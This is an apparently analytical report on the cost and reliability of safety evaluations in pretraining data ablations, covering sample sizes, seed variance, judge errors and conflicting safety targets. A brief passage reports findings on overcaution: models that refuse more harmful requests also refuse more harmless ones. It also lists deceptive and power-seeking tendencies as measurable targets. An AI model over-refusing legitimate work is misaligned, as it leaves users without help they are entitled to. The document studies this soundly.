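Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when the replies are long. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ran 20 models 80 times each on 120 competition mathematics questions. The 192,000 attempts took 7,445 GPU hours and nearly 3 billion tokens, or about 15,000 tokens per attempt. GPU time ranged from 48 hours for one model to 894 for another. Models like these write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* reports that testing checkpoints took a larger share of compute during post-training than before it, partly because reasoning models write so much. Small base models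 don't write out such reasoning, and a few hundred tokens are usually enough to see whether a continuation is toxic.

Sampling can still take a lot of compute with short outputs if the number of samples is high enough. Schaeffer and colleagues drew more than 16,000 replies per problem, and had to limit themselves to 128 problems from each of two benchmarks to keep the compute manageable. In their appendix, they estimate that one benchmark took at least 81,000 A100 hours, but the calculation uses 320,000 replies per problem, while the accompanying text gives 32,000. With the smaller number, their timings give about 8,100 hours. They needed so many replies to measure success rates as low as one in ten thousand. A safety team looking for equally rare failures in a small model would need a similar amount of compute.

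Researchers sometimes leave out a test because it needs too much compute. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting time series, set a limit of 1,000 H100 hours per model for comparisons on a benchmark that requires 25 sampled forecasts for each of 371,330 stretches of data. It projected that all six models it profiled would exceed the limit, and marked those comparisons as out of time.

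Judging answers can take more compute than generating them, even when the model under test isn't tiny. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well language models infer people's interests from their activity, uses a judge with 70 billion parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, generating the answers takes 54 H100 hours and judging them takes 108. The total of 162 hours is enough for six complete training runs at 400M-1x, but it is only about 2% of one run at 7B-2x.

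The most alarming recent cost figures are for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by 9 models at 9 benchmarks, and Hugging Face estimates that running each attempt eight times, for reliability, would bring that to $320,000. Agent benchmarks are also harder to shrink, and the best method so far cuts their cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that benchmarks that can accurately probe a model's hacking skills are becoming prohibitively expensive to build. These costs are an obstacle to testing finished models before release, but they have little bearing on data ablations, because a base model with 400 million parameters can't do the tasks.

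### Where the cost bites: tiny models and many checkpoints

In the cost model, the share of compute that a safety evaluation adds rises quickly as the training run shrinks, and some developers now train large numbers of very small models. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources, used swarms of up to 2,048 models. The smallest had 30 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens in 0.2 GPU hours, or 12 minutes. For a model this size, using an 8-billion-parameter judge to read 10,000 replies adds 58% to the operations used in pretraining, and post-training on 500 million tokens adds 50%. Based on the Pythia timings, generating the replies would take another 5 minutes on an A100.

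Even here, likelihood scoring for the 10,000 four-option questions adds only about 0.3% to the experiment's compute. A search like the one in *Olmo 3*, which also relied on 30-million-parameter models, could therefore have included a likelihood-scored safety test with almost no extra compute. A judged test would have used substantially more compute, probably to no benefit, since models of that size write barely coherent text.

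Testing many checkpoints has a similar effect. A team can rank datasets using only the final checkpoint, but teams often test earlier ones too, partly to check that a score rises steadily enough to be trusted. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) covers 26 models that differ only in their pretraining data, with 11 checkpoints tested for each. At 400M-1x, testing 11 checkpoints would raise the judge's compute from 0.5% to nearly 6% of training compute with one reply per prompt, and from 13% to about 140% with 25. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a study of more efficient testing during pretraining, evaluated 61 to 94 checkpoints per model. Testing 94 checkpoints at 400M-1x would bring the judge's compute to almost half of training compute, even with one reply per prompt.

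Capability evaluations can be expensive too. Pythia includes 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, and according to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues noted that running an ordinary set of benchmarks on all of them might cost more than the pretraining had. A team that already tests every checkpoint for capability has accepted that kind of expense. It can also save money by running the judged tests only at the end.

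### What safety tests would have added to DCLM

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments at different scales for the DCLM project. They tracked 859,000 H100 hours of training and estimated the project's total at about 1.2 million H100 hours.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, post-training on 500 million tokens takes about 13 GPU hours, and generating and judging 25 replies to each of 10,000 prompts takes about 15. If all 416 models had been that large, doing this for every one would have taken just under 12,000 GPU hours, or about 1.4% of the tracked training time. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $30,000, compared with more than $2 million for the training. The actual total would have been lower because many of the models were smaller, and a likelihood-scored test alone would have needed almost no compute.

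The compute needed to run safety tests is probably not why DCLM ranked its datasets without them. The team had suitable tests available, since its paper reports bias and toxicity results for the finished DCLM-Baseline model, though not for the competing datasets.

### When safety needs a larger model or more runs

A safety evaluation adds more compute if models large enough to rank datasets by capability are too small to show the safety outcome. A test of compliance with harmful requests needs a model that can follow a request and write something recognisable as help. If a 412-million-parameter model produces muddled text whatever it is asked, a judge will label nearly all of it harmless, and every dataset will look equally safe.

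Capability tests have the same problem. MMLU, as DCLM scores it, stays near chance up to the 3B-1x scale, so ranking datasets on it requires training at 7B-1x. A test of hazardous knowledge in the same format would probably also stay near chance at small scales, though scoring the full answers might fix this, as it did for MMLU. Changing the format would not fix a test of whether a model can give dangerous help, because small models aren't capable of it.

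A 7B-1x run costs about 142 times as much as a 400M-1x run. A team that compares 50 data recipes at 400M-1x, the smallest scale, uses 1,300 H100 hours and spends $3,250. The same comparison at 7B-1x takes 185,000 hours and costs about $460,000. Training accounts for nearly all of that cost and the safety tests for a tiny fraction, but the team would be training at the larger scale only to run those tests.

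A compromise that takes less compute is to rank all 50 recipes on capability at the small scale and train only the best few at 7B-1x for safety testing. Many developers train larger models on their leading candidates anyway, in which case the safety tests add almost no compute. But safety can then influence only the choice among the most capable recipes, so developers would discard a slightly less capable but much safer recipe before testing its safety.

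Extra seeds are the other large expense. If one run per recipe can't separate a real difference in safety from chance, the team has to train each model again with a new seed. Two more runs at 400M-1x take 52 H100 hours, while 10,000 judged replies take about a quarter of an hour of GPU time. At 7B-1x, the two runs take 7,400 H100 hours and cost $18,500 per recipe. They would also make the capability ranking more reliable, so only part of that expense should be attributed to safety. The number of seeds a safety outcome needs depends on how much its score varies when only the seed changes.

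## Noise, tooling and staff time

A safety test that costs less than a dollar to run may not show which of two datasets is safer. If harmful replies are rare, detecting a modest difference takes thousands of prompts, and even then variation between seeds can hide it. The price per run also leaves out most of the staff work needed to adapt the prompts to base models, check the judge model against human labels and keep dangerous test material secure.

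### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose that a model trained on dataset A gives harmful replies to 2.0% of prompts, and a model trained on dataset B to 2.5%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts $n$ that each model must answer:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two harm rates, $\alpha$ is the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting a real one. Each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. At the customary 5% level and 80% power, the two points are 1.96 and 0.84, so

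$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0244)}{0.005^2} \approx 13{,}800$$

The gap between the rates enters the formula squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of prompts:

| Harm rates | Prompts per dataset |
|---|---|
| 2.0% and 4.0% | 1,100 |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | 3,800 |
| 2.0% and 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2.0% and 2.25% | 52,200 |

The numbers are large because harm is rare in this example. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 50%, which is also a relative increase of a quarter, takes fewer than 400 prompts.

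Comparing many datasets requires more prompts per dataset. The 25 recipes that Magnusson and colleagues studied make 300 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms if all the recipes were equally safe. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 300, raises the requirement to about 37,300 prompts per dataset.

Sampling several replies to each prompt reduces noise less than sampling the same number of replies to different prompts, because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, 25 replies to one prompt provide about as much information as seven replies to different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts also reduces noise, because some prompts draw harmful text from almost any model and a paired comparison removes that shared variation.

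This standard is stricter than the one developers apply to capability. A team running data ablations usually picks the dataset with the higher score, without a significance test, and accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. Under that rule, about 1,250 prompts would be enough to pick the safer of the two datasets 80% of the time, if the seed made no difference.

### Why more prompts cannot remove seed variance

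The formula treats a harm rate as a fixed property of the dataset. In fact, two models trained on the same recipe with different seeds will have somewhat different harm rates. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that variation, and suppose the team trains $k$ models per dataset and gives each one $n$ prompts. The variance of the measured difference between the datasets is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{kn}$$

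More prompts shrink the second term towards zero and do nothing to the first, which falls only when the team trains more models.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 percentage points. With one model per dataset and 13,800 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% falls from 80% to about 19%. Restoring 80% power takes seven models per dataset, or six with unlimited prompts. A team that ignored seed variance in its significance test would find a significant difference between two equally safe datasets about 47% of the time. A team that simply chose the dataset with the lower measured harm rate would pick the safer one about 86% of the time with one model each. Seed variance therefore matters less for choosing a dataset than for producing a publishable finding.

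### Which benchmarks can support a decision

*Signal and Noise* offers a way to check whether a benchmark is precise enough for data ablations. Its measure of signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. Its measure of noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average:

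$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

In the first formula, $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of different models, and in the second, $m_i$ is the score of one model at checkpoint $i$. The bar marks the average in each case.

Measuring noise across a model's checkpoints avoids the expense of training with many seeds. To test this shortcut, the team trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also varied more between those runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoint noise can be substantial. One model's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points during its last 30 checkpoints.

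Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of its variation across benchmarks. The results below come from using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. "Bits per byte" is a likelihood score for the correct answer alone.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
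|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The improvement on the two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva MATH and GSM8K, seems to conflict with Magnusson and colleagues' finding that small models could not predict mathematics scores. The results probably differ because *Signal and Noise* computes decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models. A 90% in the last column means that small models predicted, 90% of the time, which large model would assign more probability to correct solutions, which is easier than predicting which one would solve more problems. Similarly, a likelihood score for safety could rank datasets very consistently without showing which model will write harmful text.

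Longer benchmarks were not always better. Most of the gain from adding questions came from the first thousand or so, and a 1,000-question sample of ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the decision accuracy of the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but required more evaluation.

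All 30 benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or code, so the results don't include a signal-to-noise ratio for toxicity or refusal tests. A safety team would have to measure it, but testing one safety benchmark on the small models that Magnusson and colleagues released would cost far less than the original study. That study's evaluations took 94,000 H100 hours, about $235,000 at $2.50 an hour, and training its 20 new models took 23,000 hours. The evaluations produced some 900,000 benchmark results on models of up to 32 billion parameters, at about six minutes of H100 time each.

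### Rankings that depend on training settings

Seeds are not the only source of instability. Wang and colleagues showed that a small change in learning rate can reverse the order of two datasets, and their explanation starts with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the training data and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on held-out text, the step changes the held-out loss by approximately

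$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

The first term measures how much training on the dataset improves prediction of the held-out text. The second depends on $H$, the curvature of the held-out loss, and can penalise a dataset that would do well with smaller steps. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the first term to a tenth and the second to a hundredth, so at very low rates the first term determines the ranking.

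For this reason, they propose training small models at a learning rate of about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ instead of the usual $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. They proved that this preserves the order of two datasets in random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough. They then tested it in a project of more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, choosing the recipes that did best on small models could leave the large model with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

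It is not known whether the remedy works for safety, because the experiments covered only validation loss and five capability benchmarks. A model trained at a tiny learning rate also learns less from the same text, which matters little for likelihood scoring but probably makes its writing worse. A team that wanted to judge generated text might have to train a second small model on each recipe at an ordinary rate, doubling the training bill.

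### Prompts, judges and human labels

Most tests of harmful compliance are designed for chatbots. If a base model responds to a request by adding more requests, a judge would mark the result as harmless even though the model refused nothing. An engineer can rewrite the request as the opening of a document or put solved examples before it, but both changes affect the replies, so the scores cannot be compared directly with published chatbot results. Capability tests need similar adjustments, and *Signal and Noise* used solved examples in every task. Toxicity is easier to test because a base model can naturally continue a harmless sentence opening.

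Running a finished pipeline is cheap. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness for less than $2 in fees. Claude Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored the replies, including its own. The other three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and would normally write fluent text. A judge that scores their replies accurately may do much worse on a 400-million-parameter model whose text is repetitive and incoherent, and it can mistake such text for safe output.

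Judge errors make the sample-size problem worse. Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. True harm rates of 2.0% and 2.5% then appear as 2.58% and 2.98%, and the team needs about 27,200 prompts per dataset instead of 13,800. Errors that differ between datasets are a more serious problem. If the model trained on dataset B wrote clumsier text and the judge flagged 1.5% of its harmless replies, that model would look about half a percentage point more harmful than it was, which is as large as the difference the team was trying to detect. Adding prompts would only make this false result look more certain.

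Finding such an error requires human labels. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,500 harmless replies for each dataset. If two people each spend a minute on every reply, that takes about 317 hours. At $20 an hour, the labeling costs about $6,300, roughly a hundred times the cost of training a model at DCLM's smallest scale.

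A cheaper approach is to have people read only the replies the judge flags. With the same judge and 17,300 prompts per dataset, they would read about 450 replies for A and 515 for B. This takes around 16 hours per dataset, or $320, and removes the false alarms. The team would still want to label a sample of the unflagged replies to check whether the judge misses more harm in one dataset than in the other.

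A good test of hazardous knowledge, such as dangerous biology, may itself contain information that the developer wants to keep out of the model, because likelihood scoring needs the correct answer written out. The team therefore has to restrict access to the questions, the replies and the logs of every run. It also has to keep the questions off the public web, where a later crawl could add them to the next training set. Checking the answers requires experts, who are harder to find than people who can recognise an insult.

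### Classifiers that change between experiments

For years, many researchers used Perspective API instead of building their own toxicity judge. This free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without version numbers or a log of changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts for testing toxic output, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models on HELM's toxicity benchmark.

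A change of this size would ruin a series of data ablations run over several months. A recipe tested in the autumn could look much safer than one tested in the spring only because the classifier had become more lenient. Rescoring all the replies on the same day fixes this, provided the team kept them and the service still exists. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released the classifier's scores for 5.9 million existing snippets, which record how it behaved but cannot be used to score a new model's output.

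They also point out that researchers used Perspective both to filter pretraining text and to grade the resulting models. In a data ablation, this favours recipes filtered with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly scores harmless mentions of an identity as toxic, the filter removes such text, the model writes less of it, and the model gets a better toxicity score.

Srikantha and colleagues rejected Perspective because an outside service can change or go offline, and used Claude Haiku as a judge model instead. But they reach Haiku through Anthropic's service, so their results carry some of the same risk. Storing an open-weight judge with the experiment avoids that risk, though someone still has to validate the judge and any replacement.

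### Slow feedback on data decisions

Safety filtering of pretraining data is expensive, error-prone and slow to show results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that a team may not discover that its curation was ineffective until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Patching the model instead is unreliable because learned knowledge is hard to remove. The filtering itself can take little compute. One multi-stage filter they describe used less than 1% of the training compute, although it also discarded many benign documents.

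Their warning is partly an argument for testing earlier. A data ablation can expose a bad filter before the large run begins, if small models show the outcome being tested. When they do not, as with the ability to give competent dangerous help, each correction requires training another large model, and often post-training it as well. A single run at DCLM's largest scale takes nearly five days on 64 H100s. Staff can do other work in the meantime, but the data team cannot use the result to choose its next filter until the run ends.

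### What AI agents make cheaper

Much of the engineering is ordinary coding, such as connecting a toxicity test to a training pipeline, storing the replies and rescoring them after a change of judge, and AI agents have greatly reduced the staff time this takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, covers how well public models do the kinds of work that AI research requires. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The November 2026 update adds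 much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, with models stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgment.

An agent's work still needs checking, because a broken safety test can fail without raising an error. If the program records every unreadable judgement as "harmless", the dataset gets an excellent score. Engineers can catch many such faults by planting known harmful replies or by reproducing a published result. They also need to build the software only once. If that took 200 hours without agents, it would average about half an hour for each of DCLM's 416 baseline experiments. The time agents save matters more to a small team that compares five datasets.

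Agents are less helpful in designing the test. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Inventing an evaluation for specialists is harder than adapting an existing toxicity test, so agents may still help with adapting one. But the results suggest that people will continue to decide what a test should measure and whether its scores are meaningful.

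Faster programming does not reduce the number of seeds needed or the time a large model takes to train. A stronger AI judge could take over much of the labelling, but a team still needs some human labels to check whether the judge makes different errors on different datasets. Restrictions on hazardous material also remain, and a team that gives an agent access to the questions has one more system to secure.

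## Why there is no agreed safety target for a dataset

Even with cheap tests, enough seeds and a reliable judge model, a team would still have to decide which safety outcome to measure. Developers roughly agree on how to measure capability. They average accuracy over a set of public exams, and few people object to a model that answers more questions correctly. Safety has no such convention, and researchers don't even divide the subject into the same categories. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li et al., 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, divides it into toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and fairness, and truthfulness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) sorts 39 safety benchmarks under seven concepts, including refusal, over-refusal and privacy.

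In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety target is hard to agree on because safety benchmarks assess a model's potential for harm, whereas capability benchmarks describe how well it performs. The potential for harm depends on people's values and on who uses the model for what.

### Seven candidate targets

A developer could score datasets on at least seven safety outcomes. Each outcome in the table is a rate of something unwanted, so a lower score is nominally safer.

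| Target | What a lower score means | Who might dispute that it is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | The model writes insults, threats or hateful text less often | Moderation teams, who need a model that recognises abuse |
| Social bias | The model's answers follow stereotypes less often or differ less between groups | People with another definition of fairness |
| Hazardous knowledge | The model answers fewer questions on subjects such as dangerous biology or hacking | Vaccine researchers and security staff, who need the same facts |
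| Completion of harmful text | The base model is less likely to continue a harmful document, such as instructions for a weapon | Developers who never release their base models |
| Compliance after post-training | The finished model helps with fewer harmful requests | Users whose harmless requests it also refuses |
| Leaked personal data | The model reproduces less private information from its training text | People who object to the collection of their data, whatever the model reveals |
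| Misaligned tendencies | The model deceives, flatters or seeks power less often in test scenarios | Researchers who doubt that a base model has stable tendencies |

Some of these disputes show up in measurements. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless.

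Bias is harder to define. In one benchmark that Desai and colleagues examined, a model uses attributes such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it gets a lower score if the share of "yes" predictions differs between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and so score worse. Someone who wants equal predictions would call those gaps bias, but others might not if they want accurate predictions.

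How much a model's hazardous knowledge matters depends on how the developer will release the model. A company that serves its model only through its own website can monitor requests and block answers. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up that control, so it has more reason to keep hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

### Filtering out toxic text

Conflicts between targets also appear when researchers change the data and hold everything else fixed. An early example is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of two public datasets. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. They measured how often the models wrote toxic text, how well the models recognised it after further training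 on labelled examples, and how well the models answered questions on other subjects.

Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising it. Most of their question-answering scores fell too. The table gives the average change in those scores for C4, a cleaned set of web pages from 2019:

| What the filter removed | Text remaining | Change in question answering |
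|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest-quality documents | 91% | +2.5% |

Longpre and colleagues note that some of the loss may come from having less training text. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised the average, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it. Models trained without the least toxic documents also recognised toxicity best on every test.

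Filtering for quality improved question answering and toxicity recognition but increased toxic output. Books may be part of the reason, since they had high quality scores and contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. But removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, so the quality score alone does not explain the result.

The experiment probably overstates how much toxicity filtering reduces toxic output, because Perspective both selected the documents and scored the models' output. The finding that filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity is harder to dismiss, since those tests used labels from other datasets. Given these results, a company building a moderation tool could reasonably choose different data from a company building a chatbot for children.

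### Adding toxic text on purpose

A single target can also give opposite rankings of datasets before and after post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus enough 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the mixture, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models with different seeds for each mixture.

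They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They repeated the test after several treatments meant to reduce toxicity. These included a written instruction to be respectful; supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers; and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes.

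| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The base model trained on the clean dataset was less toxic than the one trained on the dataset with 10% 4chan text, but every treatment reversed that order. The 4chan model's advantage was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity as a more distinct internal feature, which post-training can suppress without disturbing much else. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected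 toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.

This is good evidence that a ranking can reverse depending on when the models are tested, but not that developers should add 4chan text to their datasets. The models were small, and those trained with 4chan text also saw more text overall. The benefit has a limit, since the Toxigen score after DPO was higher with 20% 4chan text than with 10%. Strong steering lowered the 10% model's Toxigen score to 2.6 but noticeably worsened its predictions of ordinary text. With strong steering, the 10% model gave harmful answers to 38.5% of adversarial prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model, but there were only 200 prompts, so chance could explain the gap.

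A developer that publishes its base model has reason to prefer the clean dataset, while one that releases only a post-trained chatbot might prefer the other. The operator of a dataset leaderboard doesn't know which kind of developer will use the data or what post-training they will apply.

### Who disappears from filtered data

Filters meant to remove harmful text can also change which people a dataset mentions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and grouped their methods of selecting or filtering text into eight categories, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked websites and internal safety policies. Recent reports tended to describe the filters only vaguely, and the survey found no mention of any filter for some models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

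Stranisci and Hardmeier then applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl in which they had identified named people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. One widely used list of obscene words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 3.0% of mentions of post-colonial women, compared with 2.3% for Western men and 1.6% for post-colonial men. Among Western women, this list and the other harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors. They conclude that filtering for harm makes groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in pretraining data.

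Their figures support this more strongly for women than for people of post-colonial origin, and the overall shift is small. By their counts, women made up 21.5% of mentions before the word list was applied and about 21.2% afterwards. They didn't train models on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. Still, a developer trying to remove sexual content and one trying to preserve the representation of women would judge the word list differently.

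The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. One classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and another flagged only 35.8% of them. The most common matches on one word list concerned pornography, while those on the other concerned racism and misogyny. A developer who picks a standard filter therefore chooses a target, perhaps without realising it. Filtering for quality does not avoid this choice, because a quality filter based on web pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged.

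### Safety scores that mostly track capability

Developers who agree on a target may still disagree about whether a test measures it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far the results of safety benchmarks simply reflect general capability. They put the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks into a table $B$, with one row per model, and rescaled each column to have the same mean and spread. They then found the direction $v$ along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. The capability score of model $i$ is

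$$c_i = (Bv)_i$$

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Their results for chat models include:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
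| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear context | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Winogender | Resolving pronouns regardless of gender | 0.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
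| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks were much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when capability gains are presented as progress on safety. Giving more weight to BBQ and Winogender in DCLM's EXTENDED average might therefore favor much the same datasets as before.

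Later work partly confirms this. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ gave results closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. There is not enough information to tell, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly. They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, and that the scoring format explained more of the similarity between benchmarks than the concept being measured did. They caution that a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently, in which case low agreement between benchmarks does not show that they are poor tests.

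These correlations may not carry over to data ablations. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, whereas the models in a data ablation all have the same size and training length. Their capabilities differ much less, so safety scores might follow capability less closely. A data team would need to check this at proxy scale. If the correlation is high, a safety test would add little to a capability ranking, but the outcome it measures would still matter, since people benefit if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions.

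### Weak models and incoherent replies

Some safety tests give weaker models better scores. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. In a data ablation, a dataset could score well on tests of hazardous knowledge or harmful compliance because it taught the model less overall.

Incoherent replies make this harder to detect, and judge models sometimes label them harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models further on ordinary tasks such as school science and mathematics, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered the harmful ones with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a judge model from Meta,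 labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. The measured harm rate for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on the ARC science questions.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge rated replies as unsafe when the model actually lacked capability. A judge that checks for usable help would probably make the opposite error and rate an incapable model as cautious. They tested chat models trained on narrow tasks, so the result does not show which error is more common with small base models. They recommend measuring the perplexity of replies alongside their safety, because text that another language model predicts very poorly is often incoherent.

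They also found that the choice of test could change the conclusion even when the replies were mostly coherent. After training on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. For a 1-billion-parameter model, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose. This can happen when a model answers a dangerous question with harmless general information, which one judge counts as compliance and another counts as safe.

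### Three datasets ranked three ways

Suppose a team compares three datasets on three targets, with the invented results below. Every model is coherent, the measurements are exact, and lower is better in each column.

| Dataset | Toxic output | Hazardous knowledge | Compliance after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lightly filtered web text | 6% | 32% | 24% |
| B, web text with a strict toxicity filter | 2% | 36% | 30% |
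| C, mostly textbooks and science | 4% | 44% | 20% |

Dataset B is best on toxic output, A on hazardous knowledge and C on compliance. Averaging the ranks produces a tie, because each dataset comes first, second and third once each. Comparing the datasets in pairs doesn't produce a winner either, because A beats B on two of the three targets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

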